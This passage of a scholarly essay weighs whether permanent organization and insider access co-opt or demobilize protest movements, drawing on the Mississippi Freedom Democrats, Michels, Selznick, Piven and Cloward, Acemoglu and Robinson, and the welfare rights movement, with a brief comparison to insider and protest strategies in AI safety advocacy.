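# Co-optation and demobilization of movements by institutionalization

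## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Protest movements that last tend to acquire offices, salaried staff and a place in official decision-making. Scholars call this institutionalization and have argued for decades about whether it harms movements. Some hold that movements win through disruptive power, the ability to cause trouble for others by breaking rules or refusing to play their usual part, and that permanent organization and official access take this power away and give little in return. Others answer that organization and access turn protest into lasting gains. The debate concerns two possible harms. Co-optation occurs when an institution absorbs its challengers without sharing power with them, and demobilization occurs when the people behind a cause stop acting together.

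A well-known case comes from the American civil rights movement. Mississippi's regular Democratic Party kept black citizens out of its meetings, so activists, with help from the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), built a parallel party open to all races, the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party. In August 1964 it sent sixty-eight delegates to the Democratic National Convention in Atlantic City, where they asked to be seated in place of the all-white regulars. President Lyndon Johnson feared losing white southern votes. The convention's credentials committee offered two at-large seats and a ban on segregated delegations from 1968, but it would still seat any white regulars who promised to support the national party's candidates, according to the King Institute's *Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party (MFDP)*, an encyclopedia entry from Stanford University. The offer also named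 the two people who would fill the seats, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *MFDP Challenge at Democratic National Convention*. Nobody had discussed it with the Freedom Democrats, according to the same site's *Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party (MFDP)*. Martin Luther King supported the compromise, but the delegates refused it, and their vice chair, Fannie Lou Hamer, said, "We didn't come all this way for no two seats."

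Critics of access have this kind of bargain in mind, in which a movement makes a large demand and is offered a few seats, with the other side choosing who fills them. But the case does not settle much. The promise about 1968 had some value, since a group of former Freedom Democrats was seated that year as Mississippi's sole delegation. And because the delegates refused the offer, we cannot know how accepting two seats would have affected their movement. The offer certainly did not calm SNCC. Cleveland Sellers, one of its members, recalled that after Atlantic City "our struggle was not for civil rights, but for liberation."

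### The strong and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that organization and access always weaken a movement, whatever the movement wants and whoever grants the access. The best-known thesis of this kind is Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, summarizes it as the view that movements can succeed to the extent that they avoid building a strong organization. A single movement that gained staff and political access but kept its capacity to disrupt would refute the strong claim. Goldstone (2004) also offers a general argument against it, that protest becomes more common as democratic institutions spread and more people gain access to politics.

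The weak form is that organization and access blunt a movement under certain conditions. This is more plausible but also harder to test, because anyone who adds the conditions after seeing the result can explain every case, so they have to be stated first. Meyer and Laschever (2014), in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, argue that American government is fairly open to organized groups but slow to do what any of them asks. It draws in activists who can live with incremental change and pushes the rest to the margins, and a sympathetic response from officials sets the two camps against each other. Their account suggests that access should do the most damage where an institution is easy to enter but hard to change, and where the movement already contains both people who would settle and people who would not. In the four American movements they follow, the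 struggle for inclusion means settling for less, but movement politics continues.

### Movements, organizations and access

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, define a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favors changing some part of the social structure or the distribution of rewards. In their example, the civil rights movement contained the large part of the population that wanted "justice for black Americans." Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, use a narrower definition, which covers actors and organizations that seek to correct a lack of power, and to change society through the state, by mobilizing regular citizens for sustained political action. Under the first definition, a movement can survive intact while nobody marches. But opinions alone put no pressure on anyone,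 so a claim about lost power needs something closer to the second definition.

A movement organization is a formal organization that adopts the movement's aims and tries to achieve them. Examples are SNCC and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. In a footnote, McCarthy and Zald borrow, without much enthusiasm, the political scientist Theodore Lowi's rule that a movement organization becomes an interest group once it is highly institutionalized and has stable ties with a government agency. This rule would make the strong claim partly true by definition, because organizations would no longer count as part of the movement once they gained access. Amenta and colleagues avoid the problem by counting established bodies such as the National Organization for Women as movement organizations, and lobbying and lawsuits as movement activity alongside marches.

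Institutionalization is the process by which a movement acquires permanent organizations, paid staff, legal rights or regular access to decision-makers. Meyer and Laschever describe five routes: activists enter government, parties absorb a movement's ideas, legislatures pass laws, governments create new agencies, and movement groups become recognized lobbies. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, is an example of the agency route. This example complicates the case made by critics of institutionalization, because Amenta and colleagues credit the commission with giving the civil rights movement additional resources and legitimacy.

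Professionalization is narrower than institutionalization and means a shift from volunteers and members to paid experts whose salaries come from donors or grants, as when a network of local volunteers becomes a Washington office with lawyers and lobbyists. An organization can professionalize without getting any closer to power, and officials may listen to a group run entirely by volunteers.

An insider channel is a regular route to decision-makers, such as a staff job, an advisory seat, a consultation or lobbying access. The typical American example is a place on a government commission. Amenta and colleagues observe that representatives of challenging groups reach such appointed posts far more often than elected office. They caution that appointing someone who took part in the challenge differs from appointing someone who merely belongs to the population the challengers speak for. For example,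 a government does not bring in the women's movement just by naming a woman to its cabinet.

### Co-optation and demobilization

Co-optation means absorbing challengers or their leaders into an institution so that they threaten it less, without giving them corresponding power. It can be crude, as in a Zimbabwean campaign against abuses by a diamond company, described by Maguwu and Dayley (2019). The company reportedly bought off three board members of an activist group, who then tried to talk others out of a protest in June 2018. Co-optation can also happen without anyone acting in bad faith, as with community mediation in the United States, which arose in the late 1970s as a cheaper, volunteer-run alternative to the courts, under local control. Over the next quarter century, according to *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), it became increasingly institutionalized and underwent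 "various degrees of co-optation" in its dealings with the court system.

Writers use "co-optation" for nearly opposite things. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson use it to mean making contenders work with you without giving them any new advantages, so that they lose their credibility as independent actors and become politically irrelevant. Giugni reports that an earlier article by Amenta and others used it for the first of three levels of *success*, meaning only that opponents or the state had recognized the group. Activists also use the term as an accusation. *The Inner Struggle* (2025) argues that moral concepts and judgments of responsibility are inherent to how activists experience co-optation. A former member's testimony that the leadership sold out is therefore evidence of a quarrel as well as of a change in the organization.

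Demobilization is a fall in the number of people willing and able to act together for a cause. For example, a tenants' league that could once call out a thousand rent strikers and can now call out fifty has demobilized, even if its budget has doubled and its director sits on the city housing board. Budgets, memberships and media mentions are easier to count than willingness to strike, but they can rise while that willingness falls.

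### Gamson's two questions

The most widely used scheme for sorting outcomes comes from the sociologist William Gamson, who devised it for a study of 53 American challenging groups. According to *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994), Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a "valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages "during the challenge and its aftermath." Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

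| | New advantages for its people | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the challenger** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the challenger** | Preemption | Collapse |

Preemption occurs when officials give the population something it wanted but refuse to deal with the group that demanded it. For example, a city might raise welfare payments but refuse to meet with the welfare protesters.

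The scheme is useful because it separates acceptance from substantial gains. A group can have either without the other, and much confusion about whether a movement "won" comes from treating them as the same thing. But a group's classification can depend on when it is assessed. If the Freedom Democrats had taken their two seats, an observer in the autumn of 1964 would have put them close to co-optation, while one in 1968, with the segregated delegation gone, might have chosen "full response." Some scholars think this order of events is common. Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian, whose work Giugni reviews, hold that substantial gains may come more easily once a group has won some acceptance. If they are right, some of the groups classified as co-opted have not made their substantial gains yet.

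The table also does not record mobilization. A group may get everything it asked for and then lose its members because they are satisfied. It may also win acceptance but gain nothing because the legislature is hostile, not because it was accepted. "Co-optation" in Gamson's sense therefore describes a result, while the claim under discussion is about a cause.

Later researchers have also found both of Gamson's questions too coarse. Amenta and colleagues point out that democratic states routinely recognize challenging organizations, so we learn little from acceptance alone and more from asking whether challengers hold positions in the state. New advantages range from one-time symbolic benefits meant to reassure voters, to spending programs that continue until repealed, to the right to vote. Amenta and colleagues rank gains of the last kind highest because they make everything the group does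 afterwards more effective. This is a serious difficulty for the strong form of the claim, because the vote is a clear case of regular access to decision-making and it increases a group's leverage.

### Why the claim is hard to test

The main obstacle to showing that access causes decline is timing. Officials need months to set up a commission, hire an activist or draft a law, and mass protest rarely stays at its peak that long, so activists often take up a seat offered at the peak after protest has begun to decline. Leaders may also accept a seat because they see turnout falling. And officials tend to make offers to the movements that worry them most, which are near their greatest strength and so have more room to shrink than to grow. In all these situations, a researcher who counts protesters before and after access will find a decline, even if access had no effect.

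The remedy would be to compare movements that gained access with similar ones that did not, but movements without access are hard to find in the literature. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, complains that scholars favor strong and successful movements and that in-depth studies of failed ones are very rare. Comparative work on the campaigns against nuclear energy, for instance, often covers countries such as France and Germany, where mobilization was strong, but seldom Belgium, Canada or Japan, where it was weak. We therefore know much less about movements that faded without gaining access than about those that faded after gaining it.

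*Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen 2024) lists co-optation as one cause of decline, alongside repression, success, failure and absorption into the mainstream. Five other explanations for a movement's decline come up often.

Exhaustion is the simplest alternative explanation for a movement's decline. Democracy Uprising's *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, written for activists, treats boom and bust as inherent in mass protest, with many participants giving up and moving on as uprisings cool. If exhaustion alone explains the decline, movements with no access to institutions should decline about as fast as movements with plenty.

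Success can also demobilize a movement. *The Power of Incremental Outcomes* (2010) examined the US movement against the death penalty and found that victories at first raised both donations and spending on programs, then over time lowered both. The finding concerns money rather than participation in protests, but it suggests looking for decline that follows a victory rather than a movement's entry into an institution.

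Repression (arrests, surveillance and violence) is hard to separate from institutional access because the two often occur together. In the pattern Meyer and Laschever describe, institutions take in the moderates while the radicals decline, continue at the margins or are suppressed. A fall in a movement's total numbers could therefore come from the loss of either group.

Backlash is the mobilization of a movement's opponents. Meyer and Laschever think it is almost certain to follow successful mobilization, and it can set a movement back even when the movement's own membership is unchanged.

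The last rival explanation is a change in the political climate, such as when allies lose an election, a war starts, or public attention moves elsewhere. Giugni argues that the 1989 protests could hardly have brought down Eastern Europe's Communist governments without Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the Soviet alliance. When such openings close, several movements should weaken at about the same time, whether or not they have seats.

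### The AI safety field

People now make the same argument about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from about late 2025, describes a field that has mostly played an "inside game." Some of its members do safety research at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Others work in government, including at the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates such models, or at think tanks that lobby for caution. Private donors pay for much of the nonprofit work. There are also small protest groups, such as Stop AI and PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, and a few individuals have gone on hunger strike outside company offices. Some advocates fear "safetywashing," in which companies use the insiders' work as cover while they press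 ahead. Unlike in Mississippi, however, the insiders came before the street protests. There was little mass mobilization for access to undo, so the worry has to be that access prevents one from forming. The whole field may not even be a movement. It is one if a shared preference for change is enough, but if a movement must mobilize regular citizens, PauseAI fits the description much better than a company's safety team does.

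## The theoretical case for and against trading disruption for access

The idea that access weakens movements combines several arguments that scholars developed separately. Robert Michels, a sociologist writing before the First World War, blamed the growth of organization. Philip Selznick studied how a public agency absorbs outsiders, and Murray Edelman asked why people go quiet after a law passes. Piven and Cloward argued that poor people win by disrupting and waste their chances when they turn to building membership organizations. A movement could have one of these problems without the others, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

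### Michels on leaders and members

Michels was an active member of his main case, the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He published his book *Political Parties* in 1911. The SPD was then a mass party officially committed to ending capitalism. In *Oligarchy*, which reprints the book's central passages, Michels begins by defending organization. He calls it "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong" and says that an isolated worker is defenseless. He objects to what organization later does to its members.

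The trouble starts when a movement grows so large that it has to delegate. A thousand people can hardly meet regularly to make decisions, and ten thousand cannot do it at all. At first, members control their delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required chiefs to win four-fifths of the vote and negotiators to carry a written mandate signed by every member. Some early English unions filled posts by rotation or by lot.

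These safeguards fail once the work requires legal knowledge and skill in public speaking and administration. Parties then start to train specialists. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Michels reports that of 141 students from 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got a job in it when they finished, and 40 went back to manual labor.

Experience makes officials hard to replace, which gives them power over the members who elected them. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with the rank and file about a general strike. All but three won their seats back. Michels sees such resignations as shows of strength, in which leaders appear to submit to the members while reminding them that their leaders have no substitutes.

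In the last step, leaders come to protect the organization for its own sake. A worker who becomes a full-time official usually stops being working class, as Jacobin puts it, and the party gives its officials relative affluence even while it fails to change society. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the SPD's small elite came to treat the party as an end in itself instead of a means to revolution. Sociologists call this goal displacement. It gives leaders a reason to avoid disruption, because the party could lose its funds, newspapers and legal existence over an illegal strike or an uprising.

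Most of this argument explains why leaders escape their members' control, not why they become cautious. A leader whom nobody can remove can be bolder than the members or more timid. The claim about lost disruptive power therefore needs the last step, which depends on what the leaders have to lose. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied to Michels in 1966 that organizations can also grow more radical.

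Michels is also too quick to explain away cases that don't fit his argument. He admits that the Ruhr miners' strike of 1905 broke out against the wishes of union leaders, but he attributes it to a misunderstanding. The leaders had threatened a strike for months, so the miners assumed that they approved. If so, the union helped to produce a strike that its own leaders could no longer stop, and organization did not suppress disruption. Michels also doesn't think that movements would do better without organization. He remarks that the anarchists, who rejected it on principle, had almost no political influence.

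### Selznick on sharing responsibility and sharing power

Michels describes another maneuver that leaders use against challengers from below. The heads of the SPD and the unions disliked the independent Young Socialist movement but found that they could not suppress it, so they set up a central committee to guide it. The party executive, the unions and the Young Socialists each had four seats, which allowed the older leaders to outvote the Young Socialists two to one.

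Selznick developed a theory of such arrangements in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964). This definition describes co-optation from the point of view of the threatened institution.

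Selznick distinguishes two forms of co-optation. An institution uses formal co-optation when it needs legitimacy or a way of reaching the public. It creates visible posts and bodies whose members share, or appear to share, responsibility for its actions, while it keeps control of decisions. The TVA, for example, worked through local farmers' associations, which helped to run its fertilizer demonstrations. In informal co-optation, an institution adjusts to particular centers of power that could hurt it, and gives up some actual control, usually without announcing it. The TVA could not easily reach farmers without the region's agricultural colleges and their extension agents, so it left much of its farm program to them. They had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most say. In Selznick's account, this arrangement led the TVA to side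 with the colleges and agents against a rival federal agency that served poorer farmers. Betz quotes his verdict that the TVA adapted less to the people in general than to institutions with the power "to smooth or block its way."

Activists who complain of co-optation nearly always mean the formal kind, since informal co-optation gives the outsider real influence. Selznick's case suggests that which kind an outsider gets depends on how much trouble it could cause from outside. The Farm Bureau's allies gained influence over policy because the TVA needed them, while ordinary farmers got only a local association. If this holds for protest movements, a seat gives its holder influence roughly in proportion to the disruption the holder can still threaten, and that influence shrinks as the threat fades.

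The informal half of the theory has some statistical support. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used performance data from 500 organizations over five years and found that an organization's outside partners can shift its work toward its more advantaged clients. The study covers public agencies and their networks, so it supports Selznick's account of whom an institution comes to favor but doesn't show what happens to a protest group that joins one.

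Outsiders can change an institution, so letting them in is risky for the people who run it. Holdo and Bengtsson therefore study cases in which elites prefer not to co-opt their challengers. If giving challengers a seat always neutralized them and had no drawbacks, officials would have little reason to refuse.

### Edelman on symbols and quiet publics

Movements can also demobilize without being brought into institutions. Edelman's article *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) starts from a puzzle about US business regulation. Popular anger at monopolies and utilities produced strong-sounding laws, but the regulated companies then often got much of what they wanted from regulators, and the public that had demanded the laws rarely protested.

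His explanation is that the two sides want different things from politics. A regulated company wants something specific, such as a higher rate or a license. It belongs to a small, organized group with accurate information, and it keeps pressing for what it wants after the law has passed. The wider public is large, unorganized and only vaguely aware of the details. It feels threatened and wants reassurance that somebody has dealt with the threat. A new statute, with a stern preamble and an agency to enforce it, provides that reassurance. Public attention then drops before the agency has decided much, so the companies face little opposition when it does. In the terms used earlier, the public receives a symbolic concession, while the organized interests keep the tangible benefits.

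The same reasoning applies to participation. A public hearing may reassure people that they have a voice even if the officials running it have already made up their minds.

Edelman's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that organization is the problem. In his account, the public is quiet partly because it is unorganized. The obvious protection against empty laws is a permanent group whose staff read the regulations and complain when an agency fails to enforce them, and this is the kind of professional body that critics of institutionalization distrust. His argument is also hard to apply in practice, because a public reassured by symbols looks just like one that got what it wanted or lost interest. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the law did.

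### Piven and Cloward on disruption and its brief openings

Piven and Cloward set out their basic idea in a 1963 article, which Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* describes. They wrote that because "the poor have few resources for regular political influence," their ability to change anything depends on tactics such as rent strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. *Poor People's Movements* (1977) developed the argument through four American cases: the unemployed workers' and industrial workers' movements of the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement, in which Piven and Cloward took part.

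In Piven and Cloward's account, poor people seldom get the chance to revolt. Only a large upheaval, such as a depression or a mass migration, can loosen the routines that keep them in line and persuade them that their hardship is unjust and changeable. When they do act, their leverage comes from withdrawing a contribution that others depend on, as when workers stop producing or tenants stop paying rent. How much they win depends on whether the contribution matters to others, whether those others have anything to concede, and whether the protesters can protect themselves from reprisals. Piven and Cloward admit that poor people usually do badly on all three counts.

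Electoral politics then largely determines the response. Piven's *Challenging Authority* (2006) argues that each party in a two-party system needs a broad majority, so its leaders avoid issues that would divide their own voters. Disruption forces those issues into the open. When they split a coalition, or threaten to, its leaders offer reforms to restore order and keep their voters. In one of Piven's examples, abolitionist agitation broke up the major Protestant denominations and prepared the way for the parties to fragment. Secession followed, and then a war that led to emancipation. The theory implies that the same protest will accomplish much less against a government with a secure majority, which can also repress protesters at less political risk.

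According to *Poor People's Movements*, officials usually combine reforms with measures that return people to normal channels, such as setting up a grievance procedure or a new agency, giving leaders jobs, and consulting them. Once these measures have calmed the disorder, officials no longer need to placate anyone and can withdraw the concessions they find most burdensome.

Upheavals are short, and Piven and Cloward criticize organizers for typically spending them signing up members, in the belief that a large permanent organization will be able to win more later. They think this is mistaken because poor people's organizations have little to offer members once the excitement passes, and so come to rely on money and recognition from elites. Elites provide these because they fear the disorder outside, and they lose interest when it ends. The organizers are then left with a shrinking membership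 and have missed the opportunity the upheaval gave them.

Piven and Cloward objected to mass-membership bodies with dues, chapters and conventions, but they did not oppose all organization, as many readers conclude. They knew that disruption on any scale needs people to plan and spread it. They preferred networks of organizers who would stir up and coordinate action without trying to enroll everyone who took part. SNCC, with its field organizers, was closer to this model than the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, with its dues-paying branches. Piven also took part in conventional politics. The introduction to a 2015 interview with her by the political scientist Lorraine Minnite credits her with pioneering work on voter registration as well as on welfare rights.

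Read correctly, the argument is that time organizers spend on membership cards during an upheaval is time they do not spend spreading the strike. This is more plausible than a general case against organization, but a network of organizers also needs money, so funders can tame it too. Michels would add that organizers without members have nobody to hold them to account. The argument also depends on organizers being able to prolong an upheaval, or at least get more out of it, by concentrating on disruption. If protest fades whatever they do, they lose little by building something that outlasts it.

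### Interdependent power

Piven later explained this kind of leverage in more general terms and renamed it "interdependent power" in her presidential address to the American Sociological Association, published in the *American Sociological Review* (2008). She had found that people took "disruptive" to mean noisy or violent, but neither noise nor violence explains what protest movements have won.

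The address begins by questioning the usual sociological view of power, which explains it by resources such as money, weapons, status or expertise that one person can use to coerce or induce another. Because these resources are concentrated at the top of society, this view implies that people at the bottom will always lose. They usually do, but in Argentina, unemployed workers with almost none of these resources blockaded roads and forced the government to introduce what Piven describes as the first unemployment subsidies in Latin America.

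Piven responds that institutions depend on cooperation, so the dependence is mutual. Employers need workers just as workers need wages, and politicians need votes. The size of a protest is therefore a poor guide to its power. A few hundred train drivers can bring a city to a halt by stopping work on a Monday, while a hundred thousand people marching on a Sunday may not be withholding anything that anyone needs.

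Such power mostly lies unused, and Piven's later work explains what has to happen before people can use it. They must first see that others depend on them, which is hard when everyone says that the employer "gives" them work. They usually have to break rules, because many rules exist to secure their cooperation. They need to act together, often against the wishes of relatives, clergy or others whose opinion they value. They also have to get by while they withhold cooperation, since strikers need food and tenants who withhold rent need somewhere to live. The other side may also be able to do without them, as when a company moves its factory or replaces its workforce. The same conditions would apply to anyone whose cooperation AI companies need.

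Access could do damage by making these conditions harder to meet. A contract that forbids strikes makes it riskier to break the rules, and a leader with a seat on a board may tell members that patience will get them further. But access can also help. A legal right to strike lowers the risk, and a union with a strike fund can feed people for longer. At least two of Piven's conditions, coordination and endurance, are much easier to meet with a permanent organization. Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler made a similar objection in 1984, arguing that organization can help people disrupt.

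### The case for lasting institutions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make the best argument for trading disruption for access in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They ask why elites in nineteenth-century Britain and elsewhere gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Their answer depends on whether promises are believable.

In their model, the poor are usually too scattered to threaten anyone, but occasionally they can credibly threaten revolution. The elite could promise them money in future years, but the poor reject the promise because they foresee that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the threat passes. Extending the vote solves this problem by giving the majority control over future taxes that lasts after the threat has passed. A movement at its peak that expects to fade should therefore demand a share in future decisions,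 even if it could get more money immediately by demanding money.

The model also implies that if revolution threatens often enough, the elite can prevent it with temporary payments, without granting democracy, because both sides know that another threat will soon force the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its exceptionally strong socialist movement, got a welfare state well before it got full democracy. Lasting mobilization and lasting institutions can thus substitute for each other, so movements that cannot stay mobilized have the most to gain from institutions.

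Acemoglu and Robinson agree with Piven and Cloward that poor people's power comes in short bursts and that elites take back what they can afterwards. But Piven and Cloward would extract as much as possible while the burst lasts, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it is better to convert that power into something that will outlast the burst.

The model assumes that elites cannot take the vote back, but American history shows that they sometimes can. Piven describes how nineteenth-century literacy tests and poll taxes kept black people and poor whites in the South from voting, although the Fifteenth Amendment had barred racial discrimination at the polls. The amendment stayed in the Constitution, however, and Logos' *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, a review of Piven's book, notes that the amendments passed after the Civil War proved invaluable to the civil rights movement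 decades later. Winning a right can therefore be worthwhile even if people are long prevented from using it.

The argument is also limited to institutions that change who makes decisions. A seat on an advisory committee does not commit officials to anything, because they are free to ignore the committee.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a movement can extract concessions worth *D* = 10 a year while it is mobilized, and that each year it has a probability *p* = 0.5 of staying mobilized into the next. Suppose also that a gain next year counts for 0.95 as much as the same gain this year (the discount factor). The expected value of continuing to disrupt is then

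10 + 10 × (0.95 × 0.5) + 10 × (0.95 × 0.5)² + … = 10 / (1 − 0.475), or about 19.

Officials instead offer a legal right that is worth only 3 a year but does not depend on the movement staying mobilized. If the right survives each year with probability *s*, its expected value is 3 / (1 − 0.95*s*).

| What the movement takes | Value per year | Chance of lasting another year | Expected total value |
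|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions under pressure | 10 | 0.50 | about 19 |
| A durable right | 3 | 0.95 | about 31 |
| A right at the break-even point | 3 | 0.89 | about 19 |
| A fragile right | 3 | 0.70 | about 9 |

The right gives less than a third as much per year, but it is still the better bargain if its yearly chance of survival is above about 0.89, which corresponds to an average life of about nine years. At 0.70 the average is a little over three years, and the movement should turn it down. The dispute is therefore largely about whether rights last once the threat that produced them has gone.

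The comparison also depends on how long the movement can last. If *p* is 0.8 instead of 0.5, continued disruption is worth about 42, and the right needs a yearly survival chance of nearly 0.98 to match it. If *p* is above about 0.88, even a permanent right worth 3 a year is worth less than continued disruption. Organizers who overestimate how long their movement will last will turn down offers they should accept.

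The example assumes that the right's survival does not depend on protest. Piven and Cloward would object that officials start to dismantle a right when its supporters stop protesting, so *s* falls just when the movement needs it to be high. The example also assumes that the movement must choose between disruption and the right. Defenders of access would object that a movement can often have both, which would be worth about 50 in this example, and that some rights, such as the vote or the right to strike, make later disruption more effective.

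Piven's address to the American Sociological Association contains evidence for both sides. She says that once protests subsided, even their limited achievements were whittled back. But she also points out that nobody restored slavery and the South's system of segregation is gone. Evidently some gains survive much better than others, and we cannot tell from the theories alone which kind a given movement will be offered.

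### What the theories predict

Critics of access are committed to four predictions that evidence can test:

1. Tactics soften after access. Groups that acquire staff, recognition or seats should strike and sit in less and lobby more. The decline has to be steeper than in movements of the same age without access.
2. The gains are symbolic. If Edelman is right, laws that follow protest should change little in who gets what, and if Selznick is right, weak challengers should get seats on bodies that decide nothing. Budgets, enforcement records and changed decisions would show otherwise.
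3. The gains erode when protest stops. Piven and Cloward expect this of reforms in general. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies it for promises and for programs that officials can cut at will, but much less for rights that change who makes the decisions, so comparing these two kinds of gain is a fair test between them.
4. Comparable movements without access do better. This is the hardest prediction to test and the most important. A movement might soften its tactics, accept a weak law and watch it erode, and still end up ahead of a similar movement that held out and got nothing.

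## Participants' accounts of the National Welfare Rights Organization

Piven and Cloward took part in one of their four cases, the National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO), which brought together people on public assistance, most of them black mothers, from 1966 to 1975. They helped plan it, raised money for it and joined its demonstrations, but they lost an early argument about how it should work. Their history of the NWRO in *Poor People's Movements* is based almost entirely on their own observations, and it differs from the accounts of the women who led the organization. Piven and Cloward leave readers to judge how far their partisanship has distorted their history.

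### The plan to fill the welfare rolls

The main American program for poor families at the time was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which mostly supported single mothers. The federal government paid part of the cost, and states and localities paid the rest, so local officials had a reason to turn applicants away.

In *The Weight of the Poor*, Piven and Cloward (1966) proposed enrolling everyone who qualified for welfare. They compared New York City's welfare rolls for 1959 with census data on incomes. About 326,000 people received aid, but 716,000 appeared to have incomes at or below the eligibility limit, so for every person on the rolls at least one more seemed to be eligible. In an earlier draft, *Organizing the Poor*, Cloward and Piven put the ratio at nearly two to one. They counted the 539,000 people with incomes below 80 percent of the limit, reasoning that anyone already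 receiving welfare would be above that line.

Under Piven and Cloward's plan, organizers would leaflet tenements, argue rejected claims and hold demonstrations to make people less ashamed of applying. The new claims would overwhelm welfare offices and city budgets. In New York, a rise of only 20 percent in the rolls would cost about $100 million a year. White voters and the black poor, both of whom the Democratic Party needed in the big cities, would quarrel over the cost, and a Democratic administration would try to settle the dispute by having the federal government pay everyone a guaranteed income. Poor people would only have to claim what the law already promised them, which Piven and Cloward called "mass influence without mass participation." If the larger plan failed, many families would still have received money they were owed.

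### Wiley's choice

George Wiley, a chemistry professor who had become a civil rights organizer, liked the idea and discussed it with Piven, Cloward and a few activists in New York in the spring of 1966. They all wanted a guaranteed income, but according to *Poor People's Movements*, the organizers objected that poor people could start a crisis but not control it, so the plan amounted to telling them to "create a crisis and pray." They said welfare families would need an organization to defend them if taxpayers demanded cuts. Some of those present had worked in the southern civil rights movement and had seen national leaders stage a confrontation in a town and then move on, leaving local people exposed to retaliation.

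Piven and Cloward replied that officials would hesitate to slash welfare during the riots in the cities, and that a lobby of poor people would be too weak to win a national income anyway. They wanted a network of students, clergy and militant recipients who would drive up applications without signing up members. The organizers found this manipulative. They believed poor people had a right to run their own organization, with outsiders working for them as staff.

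Wiley decided to build a national union of welfare recipients first and recruit the unaided families later, partly because recipients were already forming groups. In New York and many other states, families on welfare were entitled to occasional "special grants" for things like coats, beds and refrigerators, but few received them. Small groups were winning these grants by protesting at welfare offices, sometimes as much as $1,000 for one family, so organizers could offer people a concrete reason to join. Wiley also needed the existing groups, whose members were already on the rolls, to accept him as a leader.

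He opened an office in Washington that May with a staff of four and about $15,000, a third of it from his own savings. On June 30, welfare recipients finished a 155-mile march across Ohio while others demonstrated in New York and at least fifteen more cities. In August, about a hundred recipients and organizers met in Chicago and set up a coordinating committee with one recipient from each of eleven states. The founding convention followed a year later.

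### From welfare offices to Washington

In the local campaigns, members occupied welfare offices, sometimes overnight, and occasionally tore telephones off the walls and pulled case files out of cabinets, according to The New York Review of Books' *Forgotten Feminisms*. Piven and Cloward credit the campaigns with winning many hundreds of millions of dollars from local welfare departments. Working with civil rights lawyers, the organization also helped end "man-in-the-house" rules, under which officials could search a mother's home for a man and cut off her benefits if they found one.

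Estimates of the organization's membership differ. The interviewers in Phenomenal World's *The Weight of Movements* (2020) give more than 20,000 dues-paying members and 540 local groups by the end of the 1960s. *The Mothers Who Fought To Radically Reimagine Welfare* (Demby, 2019) gives more than 25,000 dues payers at its height. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, reviewing Piven and Cloward's book in The New York Review of Books in 1978, wrote of only "a few thousand," but he gave no date and may have meant a later year. Even 25,000 members would have been less than 2 percent of the 1.5 million families on AFDC in 1968.

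As early as 1967, according to *Without Mother, You'd Have No People* (2026), congressional committees proposed freezing federal welfare funds and cutting off mothers who refused to enter work programs, and the NWRO protested. Groups campaigning for grants at local offices could not have stopped a federal law, so at least some of the national lobbying was a response to this threat and not only a result of leaders' wish for recognition.

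The largest national fight began in 1969, when President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan. It would have replaced AFDC with a federal minimum income of $1,600 a year for a family of four, or $2,464 counting food stamps. The NWRO considered this far too little and had a senator introduce a bill to set the minimum at $5,500. Its women leaders also objected that the plan would require mothers of school-age children to register for work or training. Lobbying failed to raise the amount, so members occupied the office of the secretary of health, education and welfare for a day, until police arrested them. They also held a three-hour "wait-in" at the Senate Finance Committee.

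The NWRO lobbied and then escalated, which does not fit a simple story in which activists gain access and stop disrupting. However, it escalated at the Senate, where its members had little leverage. Welfare clients could bring a relief office to a halt, but Hobsbawm's summary of Piven and Cloward implies that they could not do the same to the Senate.

The plan passed the House, but the Senate Finance Committee blocked it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Nixon adviser behind the plan, blamed the NWRO. That probably overstates the organization's power, since the committee's chairman, Russell Long, was a segregationist who complained that the protesting mothers should be doing "some useful work." Between 1969 and 1971, the NWRO lost half its members. Other leaders pushed Wiley out in 1972, and the organization closed in 1975 because it could no longer pay its rent and telephone bills.

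### Why members left

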